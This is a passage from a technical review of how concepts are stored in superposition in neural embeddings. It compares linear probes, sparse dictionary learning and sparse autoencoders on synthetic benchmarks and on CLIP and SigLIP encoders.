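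Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, had already found the same contrast for sets stored as sums of random vectors. With the halfway threshold, a width of order *s*² log *k* is enough to decode every set correctly, and a width of order *s* log *k* is enough to decode any one set correctly with high probability. They also show that noise and interference use up the same margin. If interference can shift a reading by 0.3, the halfway threshold is guaranteed to work only when noise shifts the reading by less than 0.2.

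Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, replace these sufficient widths with a sharp threshold. They assume Gaussian random directions, a random active set and a single cut-off for all concepts. As *s* and *k*/*s* grow, the simple readout goes from almost certainly making an error to almost certainly being right about every concept when *d* passes

$$s\left(\sqrt{2\ln s}+\sqrt{2\ln (k-s)}\right)^2$$

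The two square roots describe the most extreme interference among the active concepts and among the absent ones. For the million-concept example, the formula gives about 6,900 dimensions. The best cut-off lies above ½ because absent concepts, which can cause false alarms, far outnumber active ones. With a cut-off of exactly ½, the required width rises to about 11,000. These are first-order figures, and the finite-size correction that Li and colleagues use would lower the 6,900 to about 5,000.

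| Readout | Must be right for | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse decoding, constant omitted | every set | 920 |
| Sparse decoding by smallest absolute sum | a typical set | 1,800 |
| Linear, best common cut-off | a typical set | 6,900 |
| Linear, cut-off of ½ | a typical set | 11,000 |
| Linear, guarantee of Vompa | a given set, with 99% probability | 15,300 |
| Linear, constant omitted | every set | 20,000 |
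| Linear, explicit construction | every set | 2,600,000 |

*Widths for a million concepts with 100 active, without noise. The rows for typical sets use first-order formulas.*

The second row uses 2*s* ln(*k*/*s*), a formula that Li and colleagues quote for typical examples with non-negative strengths. For typical sets, the advantage of sparse decoding is therefore about a factor of four, compared with more than twenty in the published illustration. In their theory, this advantage disappears to first order when log *k* is much larger than log *s*. The nearly quadratic scaling returns if someone can choose the active set after seeing the directions. Li and colleagues prove this for probes that detect pairs of concepts.

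Detecting pairs directly is also harder for typical sets. Suppose each pair has a probe that adds the two concepts' directions and reports the pair when the reading passes a common cut-off. The probe must distinguish two active concepts from one, and the formula gives about 20,600 dimensions for the million-concept case. Reading each concept separately and combining the yes-or-no results requires only the 6,900 dimensions.

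None of these results is much help for a small set of designed concepts. For the first section's 60 present-or-absent concepts with six active, at ε = ½ and δ = 1%, Vompa's formula requires 451 dimensions, although 60 would give each concept its own direction. With six active, the formula requires fewer dimensions than concepts only when there are more than about 560 concepts. A superposition experiment with fewer concepts than that would have to rely on measured probe error.

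### What probe accuracy can hide

**Correlated concepts.** A probe can appear to read a suppressed concept by using another one. Suppose the encoder has dropped size, but 80% of large objects are red and 80% of small ones are blue. A probe for size that reads colour will have 80% accuracy and 80% balanced accuracy. Testing it on red and blue objects separately exposes the problem, because it gives the same answer for every object of one colour. Correlation can also make an overlapping concept easier to read in familiar examples and harder to read elsewhere. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose similar directions can reinforce each other when the two occur together, but not in "Christmas in July".

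**Few combinations in training.** As with the simplex earlier, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labelling of a few combinations in a wide embedding. In 512 dimensions, it can do this for 100 combinations if their embeddings are linearly independent. This is true even with 100,000 images, provided that images of the same combination have nearly identical embeddings. A perfect score on new images of the same combinations shows that the embedding distinguishes the combinations, but not that it has a common direction for the concept. One control is to train a second probe on yes-or-no labels assigned to the combinations at random. If it does equally well, the original score gives little information about the concept. A stricter test is to withhold some combinations from training. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, probes lost accuracy on withheld combinations.

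An average over concepts can hide the loss of nearly all the rare ones. Suppose probes perfectly read ten concepts that each appear in half the examples, but the encoder has suppressed 90 others that each appear in 1%. For the suppressed concepts, the probes always predict "absent" and are right 99% of the time. Mean accuracy over all 100 concepts is then 99.1%. The probes also detect 85% of all concept occurrences, because most occurrences are of the ten common concepts. Balanced accuracy, averaged over concepts, is only 55%. Reporting balanced accuracy for each concept, next to the concept's frequency, would show which ones the encoder lost.

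## Recovering concepts with sparse dictionaries: simulations with known answers

Unlike linear probes, sparse dictionaries need no labels. Learning a dictionary requires finding each concept's direction and identifying which concepts are active in each example. Simulations with known directions can test these two tasks separately.

### When an embedding has only one sparse explanation

Suppose we already know the concepts' directions: "red" points along (1, 0), "square" along (0, 1) and "large" along (0.71, 0.71). An image in which only "red" and "square" are active has the embedding (1, 1). An image in which only "large" is active, at strength 1.41, would have the same embedding. A search for the fewest active concepts would therefore wrongly pick "large" for the first image.

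This can happen because a weighted sum of the three directions equals zero. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that can cancel in this way. Here it is three. If two different lists of strengths, each with at most *s* non-zero entries, gave the same embedding, subtracting one list from the other would give a combination of at most 2*s* directions that equals zero. A spark above 2*s* rules this out, so every embedding has at most one explanation with *s* or fewer active concepts. A spark of three guarantees a unique explanation for one active concept but not for two.

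Any *d* + 1 directions in *d* dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most *d* + 1 and the guarantee covers at most *d*/2 active concepts. Random directions reach this limit. With them, the first section's 60 present-or-absent concepts, six of them active, would have unique explanations in as few as 12 dimensions.

With noise, explanations must also be well separated. The restricted isometry property measures this separation. It requires that

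$$(1-\delta)\lVert a\rVert^2\le\lVert Wa\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert a\rVert^2$$

for every list of strengths *a* with at most 2*s* non-zero entries, where *W* is the dictionary and δ is below 1. For two directions with cosine *c*, the smallest possible δ is |*c*|. Red and large have a cosine of 0.71, so their embeddings are 0.77 apart, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular directions. For all three directions together, no δ below 1 works.

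Checking this property directly is rarely practical. For example, with 60 concepts and six active, there are 1.4 trillion sets of 12 directions to test. Random directions have the property with high probability at a width of order *s* log(*k*/*s*), the requirement from the previous section.

Both conditions are stricter than necessary when strengths cannot be negative. The three arrows 120 degrees apart have a spark of three, but a search can still recover any two active concepts because every point in the plane lies between only one pair of arrows.

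### Finding the directions

When the directions are unknown, the data must also contain varied combinations of concepts. If red and square always occurred together at equal strength, a dictionary could fit the data just as well with one direction for "red square".

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) state this requirement precisely in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. For each concept, two random examples must sometimes share that concept and no other. For any two concepts, an example containing the first and an example containing the second must sometimes have no concepts in common. The strengths of the active concepts must also vary over a continuous range.

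Designed concepts can fail the last condition. Suppose every image has one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, each stored at a fixed strength. Adding the same vector to all the colour directions and subtracting it from all the shape directions leaves every embedding unchanged. No algorithm can tell these dictionaries apart, so a recovered red direction that has a low cosine with the "true" one may not be an error. Before scoring, the ambiguity can be removed by subtracting the mean colour direction from each colour direction and the mean shape direction from each shape direction. This argument is algebraic, and none of the simulations below tests it.

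Two-valued concepts need similar care. After an experimenter subtracts the mean embedding, a concept's two values, such as red and blue, may lie at opposite ends of one direction. An SAE that allows only positive activations then needs two learned directions for that concept, and a one-to-one matching between concepts and learned directions leaves one of them unmatched.

### What collapse does to a dictionary

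Dimensional collapse changes both problems. The simulations below don't include collapse, because their concept directions are spread over the full width, so the effects described next are inferred from the recovery conditions.

Let *P* be the projection onto the *r* dimensions that the embeddings still occupy. A concept with direction *w* now contributes *Pw* to the embedding. If *Pw* is zero, changing the concept does not change the embedding, so no dictionary can recover the concept. Collapse can also merge two concepts without deleting either. If their directions differ only in the lost dimensions, *Pw* is the same for both, and the embedding depends only on their combined strength.

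The remaining concepts share *r* dimensions instead of *d*. If 64 dimensions collapse to 16, the spark guarantee covers at most eight active concepts instead of 32. Practical search algorithms have a stricter limit. For 1,000 concepts, the first-order formula 2*s* ln(*k*/*s*) gives a limit of about six active concepts at a time in 64 dimensions and one in 16.

An uneven spectrum is less destructive in principle, because a noiseless search can use weak dimensions too. Learning the dictionary may still fail, because reconstruction error gives little weight to weak concepts. In the earlier example of unreliable captions at τ = 0.01, size accounted for 1.1% of the squared length. A linear probe could read size perfectly, but a dictionary could omit it and still explain 98.9% of the variance.

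Collapse also makes scores harder to interpret. If an encoder no longer encodes object size, the average embeddings of large and small objects differ only by sampling noise. Rescaling that difference to length one gives a random "true direction" to match against, so an experimenter should check the difference's length before rescaling it. Chance matches also get closer when the embeddings occupy fewer dimensions. With 3,200 random learned directions, the best match to a given true direction typically has a cosine of about 0.35 in 100 dimensions and 0.75 in 16. In 16 dimensions, about 17% of true directions would have a match above 0.8 even if the dictionary had learned nothing.

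### Concepts in new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues made the fullest comparison of probes, SAEs and sparse search, testing them on concept combinations missing from the training data.

The three arrows show why a linear probe can fail this test. In this example, each active concept has a random strength between 0 and 1, and a probe is trained to detect when the first concept's strength exceeds ½. The training data pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A probe that ignores the second arrow can be right on every training example. When the first and third concepts appear together, the probe's reading is the first concept's strength minus the third's. Its accuracy drops to 62.5%, and it detects only a quarter of the cases where the first concept's strength exceeds ½. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' version, the first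 arrow can be twice as long, and their formula then gives an accuracy of 75%.

A sparse search recovers both strengths because it looks for the pair of arrows that explains the point. An SAE did not learn to do this in the toy experiment. With a larger encoder, it recovered the pairs in its training data almost perfectly, but it used those same pairs to explain every example of the new pair.

For the main experiments, they drew random directions for between 50 and 10,000 concepts, usually with ten active. In training, the first concept occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list. In the held-out test, it occurred only with concepts from the second half. They compared linear probes and several SAE designs with two methods based on per-example search:

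- **Search with the true directions** showed what a perfect dictionary would allow. The algorithm, FISTA, starts with all strengths at zero. It repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks them slightly and sets the smallest to zero.
- **Classical dictionary learning** alternated between this search and updating the directions.

With the true directions, the search's estimates correlated at 0.95 or higher with the true strengths on familiar combinations, and its accuracy on held-out ones was about 97%, at every number of concepts tested. As the width increased, recovery changed sharply from poor to good at about 2*s* ln(*k*/*s*) dimensions. SAEs also improved with width, but levelled off at correlations of 0.2 to 0.5.

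With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, classical learning reached a correlation of about 0.98 after 1,000 training examples. Its accuracy on held-out combinations was 88%, compared with 68% for the linear probe and less for the SAEs. Two SAE designs stayed at correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and a third fell from 0.45 to below 0.1.

### Wrong directions or a weak encoder

Running the per-example search on an SAE's learned directions did little to improve recovery, and correlations for most designs remained between about 0.15 and 0.4. Starting the search from the SAE's own activations made no difference once the search had converged. Rescaling the learned directions did not help either, so their lengths were not the problem. Varying the search's sparsity penalty improved recovery modestly, for example from 0.25 to 0.4 with 5,000 concepts, but recovery was still far worse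 than with the true directions.

The exception was the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of activations per example. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and about 90% were close. A search using these directions reached a correlation of about 0.87 on held-out combinations. Its encoder was a large part of the remaining problem, since only about half of the concepts it activated were present.

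With 5,000 concepts, the TopK encoder still activated about ten concepts per example, but only 3% of them were correct. An SAE with ordinary ReLU activations activated about 120, of which roughly one was correct. The paper is inconsistent about TopK's directions at this scale. Its text describes the earlier advantage as gone, but a figure caption reports cosines above 0.9 at all sizes.

Classical learning also failed with many concepts. Its correlation fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the main obstacle. But these runs used 5,000 training examples with ten active concepts each, so each of the 10,000 concepts occurred only about five times. In the smaller experiment, classical learning did poorly when each concept occurred about ten times and well when it occurred about 100 times. A shortage of data may therefore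 partly explain the failure at scale. The SAEs' failure with 100 concepts is harder to explain this way, because they had up to 100,000 examples.

On language model activations, whose true directions are unknown, the differences were small. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy with classical codes, 95.6% with raw activations and 94.6% with a TopK SAE. These tests did not withhold combinations.

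### A setting near the limit of recovery

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* simulated concepts as 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. All concepts were equally common, and an average of 20 were active at a time. The SAEs were given the correct number of directions and the correct target for how many to activate, but three of the four designs still failed. One of them matched only three of the true directions with a cosine above 0.8.

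Random directions in 100 dimensions have a spark of 101, so 20 active concepts have a unique explanation in principle. However, the usual sparse search would probably fail to find it on most examples, even with the true directions, because the formula for the width it needs, 2*s* ln(*k*/*s*), gives 203, about twice the actual width.

Yet the fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions, so they were learnable. A dictionary can find the directions even when it cannot fully decode any one example, because it can combine evidence from many examples. The paper attributes TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of activations per example. The other designs control only the average number or use a softer penalty.

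Recovery was harder when some concepts were much more common than others. In another run, the most common concepts occurred in about 6% of examples and the rarest in about three per million. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them for common concepts. Each example still had about 20 active concepts on average, so crowding alone does not explain the drop. A designed dataset with equally common concepts may therefore give an SAE an easier task than natural images would.

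### SynthSAEBench and the effect of width

SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, adds more of the structure found in natural data. Its 16,384 concept directions share 768 dimensions, and about 34 concepts are active per example. Concept frequencies range from 0.05% to 40% before other constraints apply. About two-thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies, in which a specific concept such as "dog" can be active only if a general one such as "animal" is. Siblings such as "dog" and "bird" are never active together, and other concepts are weakly correlated.

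Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 learned directions on 200 million examples. They used fewer directions than concepts because real models probably have more concepts than any SAE has directions.

The best design, Matryoshka, reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. It trains nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the data on their own, which encourages it to learn common concepts first. Supervised linear probes for the 4,096 most common concepts averaged 0.974. The probe score averages over concepts, whereas the SAE score pairs each learned direction with its best-matching concept and averages over directions, so a concept that no direction represents does not lower the SAE score.

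Linear probes do well on SynthSAEBench but poorly on Barin-Pacela and colleagues' held-out combinations, probably in part because of crowding. SynthSAEBench has about 23 dimensions per active concept, while 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, with ten active, leave fewer than five. SynthSAEBench also tests probes on combinations drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the width from 256 to 1,536, keeping the rest of the data model the same. This is the closest of these experiments to a collapse. By their formula for random directions, the absolute cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbor is about 0.25 at width 256, 0.15 at 768 and 0.10 at 1,536. As the width shrank, most SAE designs explained less variance. The matching pursuit SAE explained more, but its F1 fell and its directions matched the true ones less closely.

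Matching pursuit takes the learned direction that best fits the embedding, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on what remains. Suppose two concepts with cosine 0.4 are active at strengths 1 and 0.5. The first step assigns a strength of 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 to the stronger concept, and the second assigns 0.42 to the weaker. FISTA would keep adjusting both values together. More overlap also gives matching pursuit more ways to fit an embedding with the wrong directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this freedom lets it fit accidental overlap instead of learning the concepts.

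The two synthetic studies found different designs best. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also ran its four designs on SynthSAEBench. With 20 activations per example, TopK had an average best-match cosine of 0.64, while Matryoshka had the lowest, 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka best, but did not test ordinary TopK. They also used different training settings and matched directions one to one, so the scores are not directly comparable.

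### Do two training runs find the same concepts?

Researchers can compare two SAE training runs on a real model even without a list of its true directions. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if independent runs give nearly the same directions and activations, apart from order and sign. They prove that agreement on the directions is not enough, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well with different sets of active concepts, as in the example of "red and square" and "large".

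Their sufficient condition relaxes the restricted isometry property by covering only sets of directions active in either of two examples that occur, instead of every possible set. To estimate how well a dictionary meets it, they compute the average squared deviation from 1 of the eigenvalues of $W_S^\top W_S$, where $W_S$ contains the directions in one such set *S*. For two directions with cosine *c*, this deviation is *c*². For 2*s* random directions, it averages (2*s* − 1)/*d*, so collapse to *r* dimensions would raise it to (2*s* − 1)/*r*.

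If this condition and the requirements on combinations and strengths hold, the theorem bounds how much two SAEs can differ. This bound goes to zero as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

In the simplest simulation, 4,096 random directions shared 768 dimensions, and 40 concepts were active with positive or negative strengths. The experiment first compared an ordinary TopK SAE with one that allowed negative activations. It then added a penalty for poorly separated directions, and finally an encoder that refined its output over five steps.

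| SAE | Reconstruction error | Cosine between runs' directions | Overlap of active concepts, own encoder | Overlap, per-example search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Separation penalty added | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Overlap is the number of concepts active in both runs divided by the number active in either.*

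In the second row, the one-pass encoder was the main weakness, which contrasts with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' main result. The directions from different runs already agreed well, and a better search nearly doubled the agreement on active concepts. This may be because the simulation left more room for sparse search, since 2*s* ln(*k*/*s*) is about 370, less than half the width, and because it provided far more training examples. Which component fails may therefore depend on the setting.

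The penalty made no difference in this run because the random directions were already well separated, with a measured value of about 0.10, as the formula predicts. In a harder run with clustered directions, the penalty lowered this value from 0.23 to 0.10 and raised the overlap of active concepts from 0.39 to 0.50. The five-step encoder raised the overlap to 0.87, although its directions were as poorly separated as those without the penalty.

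Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than agreement with the true concepts, because two runs could make the same mistake, such as merging concepts that usually occur together. When experimenters design the concepts themselves, they can measure both kinds of agreement and test whether agreement between runs predicts accuracy.

### Overlap matters when concepts occur together

The isometry condition above already ignores combinations that never occur. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, extend this idea by weighting overlap by use. For two learned directions $w_i$ and $w_j$ with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$, they define effective interference as

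$$I_{ij}=(w_i\cdot w_j)\,\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$$

The effective interference between two directions is the product of their cosine, the fraction of examples in which both are active, and the average product of their activations in those examples. If every active direction has an activation of 1, two directions with cosine 0.5 that are both active in 1% of examples have an effective interference of 0.005. Two with cosine 0.1 that are both active in 20% of examples have an effective interference of 0.02, four times as much.

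In images of single objects, red and blue never occur together, so by this measure their overlap does no harm, but red and square often occur together. An encoder could therefore place colours close to one another while keeping colours and shapes nearly perpendicular, and a dictionary might then recover the concepts more easily than we would expect from the average overlap. The simulations with random directions do not test this possibility.

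The measure does not distinguish frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones unless one reports its three factors separately. Its sign shows only whether two components lengthen or shorten the reconstruction, so a positive value is not necessarily harmful. The measure describes the learned dictionary, so it omits interference between any two true concepts that the dictionary has merged.

An SAE's architecture can change the overlap it finds between directions. Costa and Tolooshams analyse an SAE that uses the same unit-length directions to encode and decode and has no offsets. If its activations on a set of directions are optimal and varied enough, those directions must be perpendicular. If the true directions of red and square had a cosine of 0.3, this SAE would tend to learn perpendicular versions of them, even while reconstructing well. Separate encoder weights, offsets or adjustable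 encoder strengths let the overlap remain. In experiments on a language model's activations, the more constrained designs reduced overlap mainly among directions that were active together.

### Why good reconstruction is weak evidence

The failed designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* explained 67% to 73% of the variance. A rough calculation suggests that an ideal encoder could reach the lower end of that range with a dictionary of random directions unrelated to the data. Given an arbitrary embedding in 100 dimensions and 3,200 such directions, the 20 that align best with the embedding have an average squared cosine of about 0.08 with it. Fitting their strengths by least squares explains about 68% of the embedding's squared length.

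The same study also trained SAEs on language-model activations with the SAE directions fixed at random values, which allows a check on this estimate. For an SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions and 160 active, the calculation predicts 43% explained variance, and the measured value was also 43%. For one on Llama-3-8B, the prediction is 31% and the measured value was 27%. The close agreement on Gemma is partly luck, since real activations are not spread evenly over all dimensions. When the directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, the explained variance on Gemma rose to 79%. Full training reached 85%.

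The reconstruction score also depends far more on common concepts than on rare ones. In the run with uneven frequencies, the most common 9% of concepts account for nearly 60% of the variance, and the rarer half accounts for less than 1%. An SAE could therefore miss the rarer half with almost no effect on its score.

An SAE with lower reconstruction error can even be less consistent across training runs. On DINOv2, an image encoder, Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder had the lowest error of their four SAEs, 0.191, but different training runs overlapped in only 36% of active concepts. The SAE with the separation penalty had an error of 0.237 and an overlap of 59%. Near-zero error would be much stronger evidence if the theorem's other conditions held, but the SAEs' errors on real activations were far from zero.

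Other scores that do not use the true directions can fail. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared standard benchmark scores with the SAEs' known quality. One score measures how well removing selected SAE activations corrects a biased classifier. When many activations were removed, better SAEs tended to score lower. On a language model, that score and another based on removing activations fell during training in some settings.

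Collapse would make the reconstruction score still more misleading, because embeddings would be easier to reconstruct even though their concepts would be harder to recover. By the same calculation, 20 directions chosen from 4,096 random ones explain about 26% of an embedding's squared length in 512 dimensions. If the embeddings collapse to 50 dimensions and the directions lie within those dimensions, the figure rises to more than 80%.

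## Measurements on CLIP and other deployed encoders

Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a deployed encoder, because models such as CLIP were trained on large collections of web images with uncontrolled captions. Researchers can run such an encoder on rendered images whose concepts they chose, or study its embeddings without labels. Some of the patterns they find resemble what the theory predicts, but they cannot use these methods to count the concepts an encoder has lost.

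### Dimensions with little variance

The most direct search for dimensional collapse in these models is *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* by Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026). They computed covariance spectra for six CLIP and SigLIP models from more than a million images and a million captions. With each spectrum scaled to sum to one, every model's eigenvalues dropped sharply below about 0.00025. They called the dimensions below this threshold noise, removed them and repeated zero-shot classification, in which the model picks the class name whose text embedding is most similar to the image's.

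| Model | Width | Noise dimensions | Accuracy before | Noise removed | As many random dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 512 | 14 (3%) | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 512 | 21 (4%) | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 768 | 164 (21%) | 91.2% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 768 | 118 (15%) | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 768 | 185 (24%) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 85.2% |
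| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 1,024 | 405 (40%) | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.9% |

*Accuracy is the share of ImageNet photographs whose class is among the model's top five guesses.*

This collapse is milder than the one Jing and colleagues found in SimCLR, because the eigenvalues become small but do not reach zero. The comparison between widths is also not quite fair, because the noise threshold is fixed at 0.00025. An average dimension holds 0.0020 of the variance at width 512 but only 0.0010 at width 1,024, so more dimensions fall below the threshold in a wider model even if the spectrum has the same shape.

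The low-variance dimensions may also hold rare concepts. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the images that projected most strongly onto them were mostly placeholders for pictures that were no longer available. When Grzywaczewski and colleagues estimated the image covariance from ImageNet alone, the strongest projections came from pictures related to Marvel films instead. A concept present in 1% of images produces about 4% as much variance as one present in half of them, if both shift the embedding by the same distance. A small eigenvalue can therefore mean that a concept is rare in the sample.

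ImageNet accuracy would not reveal the loss of a property that class names don't mention, such as an object's orientation. In the earlier example of unreliable captions, a low temperature left size with only about 1% of the squared length, but a probe could still read it. CLIP's temperature is low enough that the same could happen there. Probing designed concepts before and after removing the noise dimensions would test whether those dimensions matter.

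*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) measured effective rank in CLIP for 30 combinations of five image encoders and six text encoders, using the entropy of the singular values on 25,600 training images. Larger text encoders substantially raised the effective rank of both image and text embeddings, while the size of the image encoder made little difference. Linear-probe accuracy followed the same pattern. But a larger text encoder can lower zero-shot accuracy, so a higher effective rank does not guarantee that captions and images match better.

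### How much of an embedding is a sum of concepts

Uselis and colleagues tested their theory of compositional generalization on pretrained CLIP and SigLIP models, and on image-only DINO models, with widths from 384 to 1,280. They used three datasets with designed concepts:

- **PUG-Animal** has four concepts, including 68 characters and 64 backgrounds.
- **dSprites** has the six concepts listed in the first section.
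- **MPI3D** has seven concepts, including an object's colour, shape and position.

For each model, they estimated one vector per concept value by averaging, and measured how much of the variance the sums of these vectors explained. They made this R² score stricter by keeping only the part of the embedding that linear probes for the concepts used, and by whitening it (rescaling it so that every direction had the same variance). In one of their examples, an embedding that contained nothing about the second of two concepts scored 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 after.

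The pretrained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for untrained networks. An embedding that lacks a concept entirely can score 0.564, so these scores do not show that every concept is present. Probe accuracy for each concept is better evidence of that.

The datasets contain exactly one image per combination of concept values, so differences between images of the same combination cannot explain the remaining 40% to 60%. Apart from camera noise in MPI3D, this remainder must come from interactions between concepts. Uselis and colleagues found it spread over many dimensions and describe it as unstructured, but many separate products of concept values, like those that help represent scenes with two objects, could look the same.

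**Overlap between concepts.** Directions for different concepts had an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. These directions are close to perpendicular, but random directions in 768 dimensions would average only 0.03. The measured overlap matches that of random directions in about 45 to 80 dimensions, possibly because an encoder uses few of its dimensions for such similar images. This does not show that it uses equally few for natural photographs.

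**Dimensions per concept.** Ordered properties such as size or position usually needed no more than four dimensions, and often only one or two, to capture 95% of the variance between their values. Unordered properties such as the character needed more. Low counts for ordered properties are expected in a crowded embedding space, but a model with plenty of room could produce them too, since a property like size is naturally one-dimensional.

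**Unseen combinations.** Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested the probes on others. Models with higher R² scores were more accurate, and this correlation held when the training share varied from 0.1% to 99.9%. It also held on ImageNet-AO, a set of images described by an adjective and a noun, with text embeddings as the probes. These results fit the theory that additive embeddings generalize better. But the survey compares existing models that also differ in size and training data, so it does not show that making an embedding more additive would improve generalization.

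These measurements do not test superposition, because even if every concept value had to produce a fixed probe score, the largest of the three datasets would need only 135 dimensions, far fewer than the narrowest model has. The concept directions might overlap because the encoder also stores thousands of other concepts, but an encoder with more dimensions than concepts could show the same overlap. A direct test would need more designed concepts than dimensions.

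### Crowded scenes

*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) came closer to testing interference because it varied the number of objects in a scene. Its probes predicted which of eight colours a particular object, such as the cube, had, which requires information about which colour belongs to which object. The test scenes paired colours and objects in ways that the training scenes did not.

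With two objects from CLEVR, probes were right 96% of the time on image embeddings and 100% on text embeddings. In the experiment with more objects, image accuracy fell gradually from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, while text accuracy stayed above 80%.

This pattern is expected if concepts overlap rather than being suppressed. But the size of the decline is hard to explain by too few dimensions. By the earlier formula for random directions, even with 50 other active concepts in 768 dimensions, a simple yes-or-no readout would be wrong only about 2.5% of the time. Text embeddings also keep the information much better than image embeddings with the same number of dimensions.

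Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that the image encoder has a harder task than the text encoder. A caption names each object with separate words, whereas the pixels of different objects overlap in a crowded image. An encoder that fails to separate two objects will produce a poor embedding at any width. Captions may also contribute, because if they seldom describe every object in a busy photograph, training does little to make the image encoder store all of them. Fine-tuning the same encoder on crowded scenes would help separate these causes from width, since width would not be the limit if accuracy recovered without a wider embedding. Koishigarina and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on two-object scenes, where image accuracy rose from 96% to 99%.

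The 60% accuracy in crowded scenes also means that the embeddings still link many colours to their objects. With two objects, guessing is right about half the time if a model's embeddings encode which colours are present but not which object has each colour. Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a model as a control, and probes on its image embeddings reached 66%. This kind of guessing is less accurate when there are more objects of different colours.

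In another experiment, probes had to detect a single red sphere among red cubes and green spheres. They were right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. Chance is 50% in this task and 12.5% in the colour task. After correcting for guessing, the two results are similar, at about 60% and 54% of the possible improvement over chance. Although these scenes contain many objects but few distinct concepts, the higher raw accuracy is therefore weak evidence that adding concepts does more harm than adding objects.

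Failure at zero-shot classification or retrieval is weak evidence that an encoder has suppressed a concept. When CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right only 58% of the time on the CLEVR test set. Applying a trained linear map to the text embeddings raised this to 95% without changing either encoder. The image and text embeddings both contained the information needed to tell the captions apart, but in different directions.

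### What sparse autoencoders find in CLIP

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, tested whether CLIP's embeddings have preferred directions, a check one can make before looking for concept directions without labels. They compared embeddings of ImageNet photographs with copies in which they had rotated each embedding at random. The originals had clear preferred directions, while CLIP's embeddings of white-noise images did not. Superposition, perpendicular concepts and nonlinear packing can all produce preferred directions, so the test rules out a structureless cloud but does not distinguish among these three. Zhao and colleagues then decompose the embeddings using only perpendicular directions, so their method cannot find more concepts than dimensions.

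SAEs can look for more directions than an embedding has dimensions. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained several SAE designs on the 768-dimensional embeddings of CLIP ViT-L/14, each with 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 directions. Their hierarchical version must reconstruct each embedding several times, first from its 64 strongest activations and then from progressively more. With 6,144 directions, one variant left 0.7% of the variance unexplained on ImageNet. A classifier gave the same prediction for the original and reconstructed embeddings 98.7% of the time.

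That variant set 83% of its activations to zero, which still left about 1,050 active directions per image. The embedding has only 768 dimensions, so any embedding that can be built from positive amounts of these directions can be built from at most 768 of them. This degree of sparsity therefore hardly restricts the reconstruction. A conventional SAE trained with 64 activations left 17% of the variance unexplained. Simulations have already shown that a model can reconstruct its inputs well without recovering the true concepts.

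To see which directions had a clear meaning, Zaigrajew and colleagues compared them with the text embeddings of common words. A direction passed if its cosine with the closest word exceeded 0.42, if that cosine was at least twice the next highest, and if no other direction matched the word better. Of the 6,144 directions, 140 passed, including one for "smile". Fewer passed in larger dictionaries, with 132 of 12,288 and 121 of 24,576. In a conventional SAE with 64 activations, 238 of 6,144 passed.

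These numbers do not count the concepts in CLIP, for several reasons:

- The vocabulary contains near-duplicates such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a perfectly good direction for blue could fail the second check.
- A direction for a concept that no single word describes cannot pass.
- The result depends on a processing choice. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted the SAE's learned offset from the word embeddings, as an earlier method does, even the best matches had cosines of only about 0.2.

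They also report an average cosine of 0.002 between learned directions. Positive and negative cosines cancel in that average, so it understates how far the directions are from perpendicular. With 6,144 directions in 768 dimensions, the typical size of a cosine (its root mean square) must be at least 0.034.

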